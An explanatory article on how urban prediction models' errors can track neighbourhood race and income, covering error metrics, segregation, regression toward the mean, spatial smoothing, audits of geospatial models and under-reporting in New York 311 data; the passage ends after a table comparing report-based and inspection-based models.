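# Spatial disparities in urban prediction error: how model residuals can track the racial and income makeup of neighbourhoods

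## What a residual shows and a city-wide average hides

Urban prediction uses statistical or machine-learning models to estimate a quantity for each part of a city, such as house prices, ride demand in the next hour, or crimes next week. Developers usually judge these models by their average error across the city. That average can be low even when a model makes larger errors in some neighbourhoods than in others, or consistently predicts too high or consistently too low there. If those neighbourhoods also differ in race and income, the errors can differ by race and income too, even if neither was an input to the model.

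### From city records to a forecast

The modeller first chooses a spatial unit, such as an administrative district, a grid square, a census area or a single property. The modeller then collects past records for each unit, adds other information that might help (the features), and fits a model that turns these inputs into one number per unit.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-enhancing deep learning for ride-hailing demand prediction*, divided Chicago into one-kilometre squares and analysed 175 of them. For each square, they counted the trips with companies such as Uber and Lyft that began there each hour. Their neural networks predicted the next hour's count from the counts for the previous six hours, the time of day, the type of day, holidays and rainfall. The researchers trained the networks on 265 days of data and measured the errors on a later 124-day period.

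Home-price models follow the same steps with different data. A textbook chapter, *Intro to geospatial machine learning, Part 2*, predicts Boston sale prices from floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms, building style and nearby crime. It predicts the price of each sale separately, so the analyst must average the errors of all the sales in a neighbourhood to find the error for that neighbourhood.

### The residual and three ways to average it

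A residual is the observed value minus the predicted value for one place and time. If 100 people wanted a ride and the model predicted 85, the residual is +15, which means the model under-predicted. A negative residual means it over-predicted. *Mitigating Spatial Disparity in Urban Prediction Using Residual-Aware Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (Zhuang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses this sign convention. The Boston chapter subtracts the observed value from the predicted value, so its positive errors are over-predictions, and anyone comparing the two has to reverse the signs in one of them.

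Three common measures condense many residuals into one figure. Write y for the observed value in a unit, ŷ for the predicted value and N for the number of units:

- Mean absolute error (MAE) ignores the signs and averages the sizes: MAE = (1/N) Σ |y − ŷ|.
- Mean percentage error (MPE) divides each residual by the observed value and keeps the sign: MPE = (1/N) Σ (y − ŷ)/y.
- Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) does the same without the sign: MAPE = (1/N) Σ |y − ŷ|/y.

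Suppose four neighbourhoods each have a true demand of 100 rides.

| Neighbourhood | Observed | Predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 105 | −5 |
| B | 100 | 105 | −5 |
| C | 100 | 105 | −5 |
| D | 100 | 85 | +15 |

The mean residual and the MPE are both 0, the MAE is 7.5 rides and the MAPE is 7.5%. The city-wide forecast of 400 rides is exactly right, but the forecast for neighbourhood D is 15 rides too low. An operator that placed 400 vehicles according to this forecast would have five standing idle in each of A, B and C while 15 people waited in D. Another model might miss by 7.5 rides in every neighbourhood, too high in two and too low in the other two, and have the same mean residual, MPE, MAE and MAPE.

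Percentage errors account for the level of demand. A shortfall of five rides adds the same amount to the MAE everywhere, but it is 50% of demand where ten people wanted a ride and 1% where 500 did. Percentage error is undefined when observed demand is zero, so Zheng and colleagues leave out any square and hour with observed demand of 0.1 or less. This removes the hours in which a model predicted rides and no one took any, which are all over-predictions. If forecasts are never negative, an under-prediction cannot exceed 100% of the observed value. *Error Parity Fairness* (2022), which compared COVID-19 forecasts across groups of US counties, found a cluster of errors near this limit, where the models had predicted zero. Over-predictions have no such limit, and a forecast of five rides where one occurred gives −400%. A few large over-predictions in quiet areas can therefore pull an MPE down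 and mask frequent under-prediction.

A recent model of São Paulo behaves much like the four-neighbourhood example. *Crowd-Sourced Geographies of Income* (2026) estimates local incomes from the mix of businesses and other places on Google Maps. Its residuals fall roughly evenly on either side of zero, but it over-predicts income in the poorest areas and under-predicts it in the richest because its predictions bunch towards the middle. Imperfect models normally show some of this pattern when areas are sorted by actual income. Still, a city that used this map to direct aid would overestimate income in its poorest areas.

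### Attaching race and income to each unit

Trip counts and sale records do not describe an area's residents, so US analysts mostly use the American Community Survey (ACS), the Census Bureau's continuing sample survey. The Bureau publishes the results by census tract, a small statistical area. Its criteria for 2020 tracts (Federal Register, 2018) set a range of 1,200 to 8,000 people, with an optimum of 4,000. The Bureau also asks local officials to split or merge tracts where populations change but keep the outer boundaries unchanged, so that figures stay comparable over the decades.

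The ACS samples about 3.5 million addresses, according to Ricciardi's *Understanding American Community Survey Data* (2026), and areas with fewer than 20,000 people receive only five-year estimates. That includes every ordinary tract. The Census Bureau's *Using 1-Year or 5-Year American Community Survey Data* describes these estimates, which pool 60 months of responses, as the most reliable and the least current. The Census Bureau (2026) released the newest set, covering 2020 to 2024, on 29 January 2026. In a statement of 4 December, it gave January 2027 as its target for the next one (Census Bureau, 2026).

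The Census Bureau publishes each ACS estimate with a margin of error at 90% confidence. The margin matters most when an estimate is close to a cutoff. If the ACS estimates that a tract is 52% Black, with a margin of six points, the true share could be above or below half.

To join the two kinds of data, the analyst works out which tract each unit falls in. *Predicting the Past* (2025), a study of models that estimate historical property appraisals in Cincinnati, overlays land parcels on tract boundaries and assigns each parcel its tract's figures for income, poverty and racial composition. The test parcels fell in 160 tracts, with median incomes from $11,831 to $161,964. The tracts with notably high errors were on the outskirts and held very few test parcels. Elsewhere the study found no clear spatial pattern. An average over a few properties can be large by chance, so an error map should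 also show the number of observations in each tract.

The join is less straightforward when the boundaries do not match, since a grid square can straddle several tracts. Zhuang and colleagues forecast demand for Chicago's 77 zones but draw on ACS data for 811 tracts, roughly ten to a zone, so the tract figures must be combined to describe each zone.

Many analysts then sort the units into groups. Zheng and colleagues count a square as a Black community if more than half its residents are Black, which gives 73 such squares and 102 others. They count a square as low-income if more than a quarter of its residents have a household income below $25,000, which gives 90 low-income squares and 85 others. The Boston chapter uses its own cutoffs and describes them as arbitrary.

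The choice of spatial unit can change the result even when the model and data stay the same, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. Saxena, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial Fairness*, distinguish a scale effect, which comes from using larger or smaller units, from a zonal effect, which comes from drawing the boundaries differently. They warn that a system may look fair by census tract and unfair by zip code. In the example above, merging A with B and C with D gives two districts with demand of 200 each and residuals of −10 and +10. The 15% shortfall in D becomes a 5% shortfall in the larger district, and it disappears if all four neighbourhoods are merged. Saxena and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis under several plausible sets of boundaries and reporting how the results change.

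ACS figures also describe an area's residents, who may not be the people whose demand the model predicts. Someone who orders a ride downtown may live across the city. So if a model under-predicts demand in majority-Black areas, we cannot tell from that alone what its error is for Black riders.

### Why segregation turns a map of errors into a racial gap

In a city of two halves with equal populations, a model could over-predict by 5 in every northern neighbourhood and under-predict by 5 in every southern one. If Black residents make up half the population on each side, the average residual where they live is 0, as it is for everyone else, so the error varies by location but not by race.

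If the north is instead 13% Black and the south 88%, the average residual is about +3.7 where Black residents live and about −3.8 where everyone else lives. The gap between the groups rises from 0 to 7.5, out of a possible 10, even though the model and its errors are unchanged. With shares of 40% and 60%, the gap would be 2.

The lopsided shares come from Chicago, where Zheng and colleagues report that most of the northern part of their study area is less than 13% Black and most of the southern part more than 88%, with low-income residents also concentrated in the south. Chicago is an extreme case, but segregation is common across urban America. Carlson, Logan and Won, in *The Changing Spatial Pattern of Metropolitan Racial Segregation, 1900-2020*, tracked the separation of Black and white residents in 219 metropolitan areas. It peaked around 1960 and has since fallen below its 1930 level,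 yet they still describe it as stubbornly high. By 2020 nearly half of it was between whole communities, such as a central city and its surroundings or two suburbs, rather than between neighbourhoods within them. Separation on that scale makes it easier for an error that covers a whole suburb or one side of a metropolitan area to line up with race. If groups lived apart only street by street, the same error would affect all of them.

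A model's errors can track race even when race is left out of the model. The arithmetic above requires only that errors vary by place and that people of different races live in different places. Saxena and colleagues point out that location in the United States still correlates with race, partly as a legacy of redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages and insurance to residents of certain neighbourhoods because of their race.

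### Unequal conditions, unequal size and unequal direction

A map of predictions can look unequal even when the model has made no error. If one neighbourhood generates 200 rides an hour and another 50, and the model predicts exactly those numbers, both residuals are zero. The difference may reflect poverty or years of poor service, and it may be unjust, but it exists in the city and the model has reproduced it, assuming the records are right, which they aren't always. A residual is the observed value minus the prediction, and disparity in prediction error means that residuals differ between neighbourhoods in size or direction. The figures below are invented and cover two neighbourhoods over two hours.

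| Situation | Residuals in the first neighbourhood | Residuals in the second neighbourhood | MAE | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal conditions, correctly predicted | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Unequal size of error | +2, −2 | +20, −20 | 2 and 20 | 0 and 0 |
| Unequal direction of error | −10, −10 | +10, +10 | 10 and 10 | −10 and +10 |

A group gap is the difference in an error measure between two sets of neighbourhoods. Each kind of inequality shows up only in the gap for the matching measure. An audit that compares only MAE or MAPE would pass the model in the last row, and one that compares only mean residuals or MPE would pass the model in the row above it.

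The Boston chapter shows how easily the size of errors can be confused with their direction. For its simpler model, it reports a MAPE of 119% in majority non-white tracts and 43% in majority-white ones, then warns that the model would over-assess and over-tax poorer, minority neighbourhoods. MAPE measures only the size of errors, so it cannot show whether the model over-predicts prices in those neighbourhoods. That requires the average signed error for each group, which the chapter leaves readers to calculate. Its code also divides this model's errors by the predicted price, whereas MAPE usually divides by the observed price, so the two percentages are best read as a sign of a wide gap in accuracy.

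The direction of an error matters as well as its size, because people act on predictions. Ride-hailing operators send vehicles where they expect demand, so an area with persistent under-prediction may get too few. Zheng and colleagues interpret a positive percentage error as the chance that someone who wanted a ride in an area would go without one if a company allocated its service exactly by the forecast. In neighbourhood D, that chance is 15%.

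Other predictions do harm when they are too high. An overestimated home value can lead to an excessive property tax bill. Zhuang and colleagues note that over-predicted crime can bring more police surveillance to neighbourhoods that already receive a great deal of it. A positive residual is therefore bad for someone waiting for a car but may be good for a homeowner paying property tax, so auditors have to establish what a prediction is used for before they can say which group it harms.

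## Why a model trained for average accuracy fits some neighbourhoods worse

Training adjusts a model to make its average error over all the training records as small as possible. That target does not require errors to be similar across neighbourhoods. Large differences can arise even when every record is correct, and incomplete records can add to them.

### One slope for two kinds of place

Suppose a modeller predicts rides (y) from the number of jobs in an area (x). In 80% of areas there are two rides per job, so y = 2x. In the other 20% there is one, so y = x. Job numbers have the same spread in both groups. The model has a single slope, b, and least squares picks the value that minimises the average squared residual, which is proportional to

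0.8(2 − b)² + 0.2(1 − b)²

The minimum is at b = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. That slope is wrong for both groups, but much closer to the larger one. For areas with 100 jobs, the results are:

| | Larger group (80%) | Smaller group (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rides | 200 | 100 |
| Predicted rides | 180 | 180 |
| Residual | +20 | −80 |
| Squared error | 400 | 6,400 |

The model over-predicts by 0.8x everywhere in the smaller group, which makes up 20% of neighbourhoods, and under-predicts by 0.2x in the other 80%. These errors average to zero (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 80 = 0), so the model looks unbiased across the city, even though the squared error is 16 times as large in the smaller group.

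Training does not move the slope towards the smaller group, even though that group accounts for 80% of the total squared error. A slope of 1.7 would cut the smaller group's average squared error from 6,400 to 4,900 but raise the larger group's from 400 to 900. Because the larger group has four times as many areas, the city-wide average would rise from 1,600 to 1,700. The imbalance grows quickly as the smaller group shrinks. If the smaller group's share of areas is p, its average squared error is ((1 − p)/p)² times the larger group's, which is 81 times at a share of 10%.

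More records of the same kind or a more elaborate curve would not help, because the best single prediction for any given number of jobs is still 1.8x. With a feature that distinguishes the two kinds of area, a decision tree or neural network could learn a slope for each. The modeller could also fit two separate models, but each would have less data to learn from. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, tried separate models in preliminary tests and found that error rates rose in both groups.

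### Bias, variance and noise

Chen and colleagues split a group's error into parts that call for different remedies. Imagine training the same algorithm many times, each time on a different random sample of records. Write ŷ for the prediction of one trained model, ỹ for the average prediction over all the samples, and y* for the best prediction anyone could make for that group from the available features. Then, for each group,

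mean squared error = noise + bias + variance

| Part | Definition | Usual reason it differs between groups | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Average of (y − y*)² | The features explain less of the outcome in one group | Measure additional variables |
| Bias | Average of (y* − ỹ)² | The model is too rigid to fit both groups | Use a more flexible model |
| Variance | Average of (ỹ − ŷ)² | One group has fewer records, or more varied ones | Collect more records from that group |

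The gap in mean squared error between groups is the sum of their gaps in noise, bias and variance, so these gaps can add up or cancel out. Bias here is squared, so it is the same whether the model predicts too high or too low by a given amount. In the two-slope example, all of the error is bias, which is 0.04x² in the larger group and 0.64x² in the smaller.

Small samples increase the variance part of a model's error. Suppose a model estimates each neighbourhood's price level from that neighbourhood's own recent sales, and sale prices within a neighbourhood have a standard deviation of $80,000. With 100 sales, the estimate is typically off by about $8,000. With four sales, it is typically off by about $40,000, in either direction. Too few training records therefore make the prediction itself unreliable, whereas a shortage of test records affects only the measured error.

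An analyst can find out how much of a gap comes from variance by retraining the model on larger and larger samples and plotting each group's error. Chen and colleagues fit these plots with the curve αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of training records. The first term shrinks as data accumulate, and δ is the bias and noise that remain. In one experiment, they trained a model on census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. It missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men, and this gap fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. They estimated that a gap of about four percentage points would remain with unlimited data.

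Group size alone does not determine which group has the worst predictions. When the same researchers predicted deaths in intensive care, white patients made up 71% of the sample but did not have the most accurate predictions. The smaller ethnic groups tended to have either the lowest or the highest error.

Noise remains even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. If people decide independently whether to take a ride, the number of rides in an hour varies around its expected value by roughly the square root of that value. Even the best possible forecast is typically off by 20 rides (5%) when 400 are expected and by two (50%) when four are expected. Quiet neighbourhoods will therefore have larger percentage errors and smaller absolute errors than busy ones with any model.

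Other noise comes from features that nobody collected. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, added census variables other than race and ethnicity to the models. This lowered assessed values in low-income and predominantly Black neighbourhoods and raised them in higher-income ones. Error fell at every income level, with the largest percentage reductions in low-income neighbourhoods. The data describe neighbourhoods, not individual owners, so some of the improvement in mostly Black areas may have gone to owners who are not Black.

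Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, no model can have equal expected error in both unless it uses new information or has extra bias or variance. Giving more weight to one group's records, for example, can move error from one group to another but cannot reduce the noise. Analysts can estimate variance by resampling, but they often cannot separate bias from noise when there are many features. They may have to try a more flexible model, then new variables, and see which narrows the gap in error.

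### Compression towards the mean

Predictions normally vary less than the outcomes they predict. The amount depends on R², the share of the variation in observed values that the model explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the average observed value. Let e = y − ŷ be the residual. For a least-squares prediction with an intercept, the residuals average zero and have no correlation with the predictions. If they had one, the modeller could use it to improve the fit. Since y = ŷ + e,

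Cov(e, y) = Cov(e, ŷ) + Var(e) = Var(e)

The slope of the residual against the true value is this covariance divided by Var(y):

slope = Var(e) / Var(y) = 1 − R²

With an R² of 0.7, the slope is 0.3. If the average income across a city's neighbourhoods is $60,000, a neighbourhood with a true income of $40,000 is $20,000 below average, and the model over-predicts its income by $6,000 on average. It under-predicts the income of a neighbourhood at $80,000 by the same amount.

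Even a well-calibrated model can over-predict income in the poorest areas. Calibration means that the places where the model predicts $46,000 have a true average of $46,000, though some are poorer and some richer. Places whose true income is $40,000 often have features that resemble those of slightly richer places, so their predictions average $46,000. The average residual is therefore zero at every level of predicted income but varies with true income. This makes over-prediction in the poorest areas weak evidence of a special fault in how the model treats them, although the error may do just as much harm.

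The modeller could undo the compression by dividing each prediction's distance from the mean by R². But this also magnifies the errors, multiplying mean squared error by 1/R², a 43% increase when R² is 0.7. Training for average accuracy will therefore not produce this correction.

Satellite maps of wealth in Africa roughly fit this arithmetic. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, trained neural networks on images of about 69,000 survey sites in 30 countries, each covering 20 to 30 households. On sites outside the training data, R² was between 0.74 and 0.76. The derivation implies that each extra point on the wealth index adds about 0.75 points to the prediction, and they measured a slope of 0.79. Averaging over whole administrative regions raised the slope only to 0.83, so the errors did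 not simply cancel out. A training target that penalised large average errors in any fifth of the wealth distribution brought the slope to 0.99 but cut R² to between 0.67 and 0.70, close to the 0.67 expected from stretching the original predictions.

#### From compression to a group gap

A model can over-predict low values and under-predict high ones without having a racial gap in its average error. For example, a least-squares model that includes a variable for whether a tract is majority-Black can still make both errors, but its residuals on the training data average zero in majority-Black tracts and in all other tracts. Without that variable, the gap depends on how much of the difference between the two groups the other features account for.

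*Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) works through a case in which the features are measured with noise. Suppose the true feature averages 1 in one group and 4 in another group half the size, so the overall average is 2. The outcome equals the true feature, but the model has only a noisy measurement of it and reaches an R² of 0.8. The fitted line is too flat, and each group's average residual is 0.2 times its distance from the overall average. On average, the model over-predicts the larger group by 0.2 and under-predicts the smaller one by 0.4. The smaller group's average error is twice as large because that group is twice as far from the overall average.

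American Community Survey figures are sample estimates, so a model that uses them as features has sampling noise in its inputs. Groups whose neighbourhoods are far from the city's average are the most exposed to this noise.

#### The São Paulo income map

*Crowd-Sourced Geographies of Income* uses up to 60 Google Maps listings from within two kilometres of the centre of each of São Paulo's 26,625 census sectors. It tests its model on 3,550 sectors in two stripes across the city, and excludes all other sectors within three kilometres of the stripes so that the training and test areas share few listings. R² on the test sectors was 0.646.

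The model predicts the logarithm of income, so the formula implies that it shrinks each sector's distance from the average log income by about 35%. For a sector with half the typical income, the prediction would be about 28% too high. This fits the study's results, in which the model over-predicts income in the poorest sectors and under-predicts it in the richest.

The researchers suggest that 60 listings may be too few to describe a dense, affluent district, and that poor districts on the outskirts have so few listings that the inputs are noisy. Both problems could increase the errors at the extremes, but some compression would occur even without them.

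The residuals also cluster on the map. Their Moran's I, which is positive when neighbouring areas have similar values and near zero when there is no spatial pattern, was 0.334. The researchers conclude that the listings lack some of the spatial information that matters for income. Compression probably contributes too. Because the residual rises with true income, it contains a scaled-down copy of the income map, in which São Paulo's wealthy sectors are concentrated in the centre. At this R², that copy would account for about 35% of the residuals' variance.

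### Borrowing from the neighbours

Many urban models also use information from surrounding areas. A convolutional network divides the city into a grid. For each square, it multiplies the values in that square and the squares around it by a set of weights, then adds the results. It uses the same weights across the whole grid.

A graph network does something similar for areas of any shape. Its adjacency matrix holds a number for each pair of areas, and in the networks that Zhuang and colleagues study, this number is larger when the areas are closer together. Multiplying the matrix by a list of the areas' values gives each area a weighted sum of its neighbours' values. Each further layer repeats this step, bringing in information from farther away.

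If a layer gives half the weight to an area itself and half to the average of its eight neighbours, an area with 20 rides an hour surrounded by areas with 100 comes out at 60, which is 40 too high. Each neighbour comes out at 95, which is five too low, because one of its own eight neighbours is the area with 20 rides. The nine residuals add up to zero. A second identical layer would move the central area from 60 to 77.5.

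Real networks learn their weights. They can give neighbours no weight at all, or a negative weight that sharpens contrasts. Whether they learn to smooth depends on whether smoothing reduces the average error, and it often does, because an area's own records are noisy. Suppose those records give an estimate with a standard deviation of σ, the area's true value differs from its neighbours' average by d, and the model gives the neighbours a weight of w. If the neighbours' average is precisely known, then

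expected squared error = w²d² + (1 − w)²σ²

The first term is bias, which grows with the area's distinctness. The second is variance, which borrowing reduces. With σ = 20 and w = 0.5:

| | Difference from neighbours | Squared error without borrowing | Squared error with borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical area | 10 | 400 | 125 |
| Distinct area | 80 | 400 | 1,700 |

Borrowing helps any area that differs from its surroundings by less than about 35 rides and harms the rest. If one area in 20 is distinct, borrowing still cuts the city-wide average from 400 to about 204, so training a model to minimise that average favours smoothing.

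Smoothing is most likely to worsen predictions in enclaves, such as a small low-income district among wealthy ones, and along borders between different kinds of neighbourhood. Where segregation divides a city into large regions, most areas resemble their neighbours, so smoothing adds little error. It is therefore a poor explanation for predictions that are consistently too high or too low across a whole side of a city.

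Features can have the same effect without any network layer. In São Paulo, the two-kilometre search areas of adjacent sectors overlap, so a poor sector shares many listings with a rich one beside it and will tend to receive a similar prediction.

*Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) found that poverty maps of Sri Lanka had larger errors in places that differed most from their surroundings. It compared each small administrative division with its eight nearest neighbours. The average error on the poverty index was about 0.50 to 0.55 where a division resembled its neighbours and about 0.80 where it differed most, although the rise was not steady. The predictions came from a random forest, which averages many decision trees and has no smoothing layer. Shared features may explain the result, and so may compression, since the most distinct divisions probably include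 many of the very rich and very poor ones.

### Audits of pretrained geospatial models

Developers increasingly start from a model that someone else has trained on many satellite images or movement records. Such a model usually turns each place or person into an embedding, a list of numbers that other models can use as features. Any weakness in the embedding can carry over to every prediction that relies on it.

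The clearest racial comparison comes from *Mind the Gaps* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which examined a pretrained model's predictions of where about 4.9 million mobile-device users in Texas would go next. A prediction counted as correct if the person visited at least one of the model's top 20 guesses in the following week. The data did not include race, so the researchers inferred each person's home area from night-time locations and used the area's racial makeup from the census.

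| Group | Accuracy using ZIP code areas | Accuracy using counties |
|---|---|---|
| White | 39.0% | 38.3% |
| Hispanic | 35.5% | 35.9% |
| Asian | 34.6% | 35.3% |
| Black | 33.5% | 35.1% |

The method assumes that users are a random sample of their area's residents and that accuracy within an area is the same for every group. The estimated gap of 5.5 percentage points between white and Black users therefore reflects only differences between areas. If the model is also less accurate for Black users than for their white neighbours, the true gap is larger. The estimated gap shrinks to 3.2 points when counties are used as the areas, because a county mixes many different neighbourhoods.

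The audit does not establish which mechanism is responsible. Kumar and colleagues suggest uneven data, different patterns of movement and biases learned in training as possible causes. They also tested a method of adding users to the training set that prioritised groups with few records or poor accuracy. It reduced disparities by up to 40%, mostly while the training set was still small, which suggests that variance is at least part of the cause. The groups in that test were also estimated from clusters of similar movement patterns.

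The evidence for satellite embeddings is less direct. Gong, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Earth Embeddings Reveal Diverse Urban Signals from Space*, compared three families of embeddings in six US metropolitan areas. R² for the logarithm of neighbourhood income was 0.44 with AlphaEarth (Google DeepMind), 0.31 with Prithvi (NASA and IBM) and 0.21 with Clay (an open-source model). Under the compression formula, the predicted income for a neighbourhood with half the typical income would be about 47% too high with AlphaEarth and 73% too high with Clay. With AlphaEarth, R² for income was 0.66 in Seattle but 0.47 in Chicago. The researchers split neighbourhoods at random between training and testing, so test areas could be next to training areas, and accuracy may be lower in an unfamiliar part of a city.

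Embeddings can also carry information about race that nobody deliberately included. Hendrix, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geospatial Foundation Models Capture Health-Relevant Dimensions of Place*, tested four model families on US census tracts and measured accuracy in ten states excluded from training. The embeddings predicted the share of residents from racial and ethnic minorities with an average R² of 0.41, compared with only 0.06 for unemployment. A model that uses them to estimate economic conditions could rely on visual features that track race more closely than they track unemployment.

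Hendrix and colleagues also predicted 40 health measures. Average R² was 0.31 in the tenth of tracts with the smallest land area, which are mostly dense and urban, and 0.39 in the tenth with the largest. This does not prove that errors are larger in dense neighbourhoods, because R² also depends on how much the outcome varies within each set of tracts. The health measures are also estimates from a statistical model, so R² here compares one set of predictions with another.

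Other evaluations have found differences between centres and outskirts, or between towns and countryside:

- *Scaling and Population Loss in Mexican Urban Centres* (2025) compared a global population grid, GHS-POP, with census counts in 69 Mexican metropolitan areas. The average size of the error was 54% of a tract's population. The grid over-predicted population in central areas and under-predicted it farther out.
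- *Applying foundation model embeddings towards urban livability evaluation* (2026) used embeddings to predict official Dutch livability scores. It reports different performance in rural and urban areas and warns that using such predictions in property valuation or insurance could entrench inequality.

A map with a decent overall score can also be inaccurate in the places it is meant to serve. In *Slum Detection and Density Mapping with AlphaEarth Foundations*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of each ten-metre square was slum in 12 cities in Africa, Latin America and Asia. Their best approach had a median R² of 0.466 when they tested it on separate blocks of each city. But about 89% of the squares contained no slum, and most of the score came from telling those squares apart from the rest. Among squares that contained slum, R² was negative in every city, so the predictions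 were worse than using the average for those squares. The reference maps came from another model, so some of the disagreement may come from that model's errors.

Language models can apply the same wrong pattern in several cities. *Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?* (2026) examined how Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, relates neighbourhood characteristics to mobility in Atlanta, Los Angeles, Miami and San Francisco. In the actual data, a higher Asian population share was associated with lower mobility in 27 of 28 comparisons. The model associated it with higher mobility in all 25 comparisons where the model's direction was clear.

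## How incomplete records hide error

A residual is the difference between a recorded value and a model's prediction. If the record leaves out some of what happened, a model can match it exactly and still be wrong about the neighbourhood. City records often have such gaps, because an event enters them only if a resident reports it, a police officer discovers it or a phone logs it.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 blocked drains in a month. The reporting rate, the share of real events that enter the record, is 50% in one and 80% in the other. A model trained on the reports learns to predict 50 and 80.

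| | Lower-reporting neighbourhood | Higher-reporting neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Real incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Recorded incidents | 50 | 80 |
| Predicted incidents | 50 | 80 |
| Residual | 0 | 0 |
| Real incidents missed | 50 | 20 |

Both residuals are zero, so the model has no measurable error. A city that divided 13 repair crews according to the forecast would send five to the lower-reporting neighbourhood and eight to the other, although both have the same number of blocked drains.

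Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 events, but the records capture only 50 in one and 80 in the other. A model that correctly forecasts 100 in each would have residuals (recorded minus predicted) of −50 and −20. A model that forecasts 65 in each would be less accurate but score better, with residuals of −15 and +15. An auditor would conclude that this second model over-predicts in the neighbourhood with less reporting, when its forecast is 35 too low in both.

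Write T for the true number of incidents, y for the recorded number and ŷ for the prediction. Then

T − ŷ = (y − ŷ) + (T − y)

The first bracket is the residual and the second is the number of unrecorded incidents. Training reduces only the first. More records from the same source do not reduce the second, because they only make the model's estimate of the recorded level more precise. Zhuang and colleagues treat biased data collection as a cause of disparity separate from the model, and describe it as inherently difficult to mitigate. Majumdar (2023), in *Towards Algorithmic Fairness in Space-Time*, warns that data with non-random gaps can bias a model even when its developers have applied safeguards.

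The harm here comes from differences in reporting rates between neighbourhoods. If every neighbourhood had the same rate, the forecasts would be too low but in the right proportions, and the city would still divide its crews correctly. Nobody can detect these differences from the counts alone, because 50 reports could mean 100 incidents at a reporting rate of 50%, or about 63 at 80%.

### Service requests in New York

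New Yorkers report problems such as fallen trees and flooded streets through 311, the city's non-emergency service. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses repeat reports of the same incident to estimate how quickly residents report a problem, without knowing how many problems there are. The first report shows that the incident exists, and later ones show how readily people in that area report what they see.

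The method starts a clock at the first report. It stops the clock when the city inspects or repairs the problem, or after a fixed limit, which is 100 days in the main analysis. The reporting speed, λ, is then

λ = total repeat reports / total days observed

If reports of an incident arrive independently at a constant rate of λ per day, the average wait between the incident and its first report is 1/λ days. For example, 50 incidents observed for 20 days each give 1,000 days of observation. If they attract 100 repeat reports in that time, λ is 0.1 per day and the average wait is ten days. The count excludes each incident's first report because every incident in the data has one. The observation period also cannot end just before the second report, because the count would then always be zero.

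Liu and colleagues' reporting rate, λ, measures reports per day. The share of incidents that residents report depends on both λ and how long each incident remains visible. An incident visible for d days has a 1 − e^(−λd) chance of at least one report. At 0.1 reports a day, that is 63% for an incident that lasts ten days and 95% for one that lasts 30. Slow reporting therefore leaves many short-lived incidents out of the record and delays the response to the rest.

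The researchers applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees from June 2017 to June 2020. They estimated these average waits for a first report:

| Type of problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or pavement problem, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

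The differences between census tracts were even larger. For comparable incidents, reporting was about three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in Queens. Brooklyn was the slowest borough, at less than half Manhattan's speed, and the Bronx was between the two.

Reporting was also faster in tracts with more white residents, higher incomes or more college graduates, and slower in tracts with more Black residents. Each association was modest. Reporting was about 6% faster with a one-standard-deviation increase in the white share of residents, and about 4% slower with the same increase in the Black share. It was slightly faster in tracts with more Hispanic residents. In Chicago, reporting was also slower in tracts with more Black residents, but the associations with some other characteristics differed.

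These estimates require people to report independently of one another. That is plausible for a fallen branch on a public street but not for bed bugs in a flat, where the people who might report them are likely to talk to each other. The city must also log duplicate reports, and unreported incidents must resemble reported ones of the same type. Liu and colleagues checked their results against data from storms, when they knew roughly when the damage occurred.

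#### Using the neighbours' reports

Later work from the same group, *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2023), estimates whether an unreported event took place. Floods affect adjacent areas, so if a tract has no flood reports but all its neighbours do, it probably flooded too. The model jointly estimates the chance that each tract flooded, which rises if neighbouring tracts flooded, and the chance that a flood there is reported, which can vary with the tract's population, income, racial makeup and other characteristics.

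They fitted the model to reports from roughly the first four hours after Hurricane Ida reached New York in 2021, when 177 of 2,221 tracts had a flood report. They then predicted which tracts would have one later. One version assumed the same reporting rate everywhere, and another let the rate vary with demographics. The two versions ranked tracts by their chance of a later report almost equally well, scoring 0.682 and 0.680 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

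The two versions matched the reports almost equally well, but the choice between them affects who gets help because they would send inspectors to different places. When the researchers used each version to choose 100 unreported tracts for inspection, the one with varying rates came closer to giving non-white residents a share of inspections in line with their share of the population.

Across three storms, the model's estimated reporting rate was 24% higher for white residents than for Black residents, 18% higher than for Hispanic residents and 12% higher than for Asian residents. These figures are averages over tracts, weighted by the number of residents in each group, so they do not compare individuals. The method also assumes that nobody reports a flood that did not happen. It is likely to be weakest where a whole district rarely reports, because a tract with no reports looks dry if its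 neighbours have none either. In a segregated city, low-reporting tracts may well be next to each other.

#### Checking reports against inspections

Inspections offer a more direct test. In *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) combined 9.6 million New York reports about 139 types of problem with about one million inspection ratings covering five types, including street condition, parks and rodents. They removed inspections prompted by complaints, since those would reproduce the pattern of complaints. They compared a model trained on reports alone with one trained on both.

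| Correlation between predictions and... | Reports only | Reports and inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Later reports | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Later inspection ratings | 0.10 | 0.53 |

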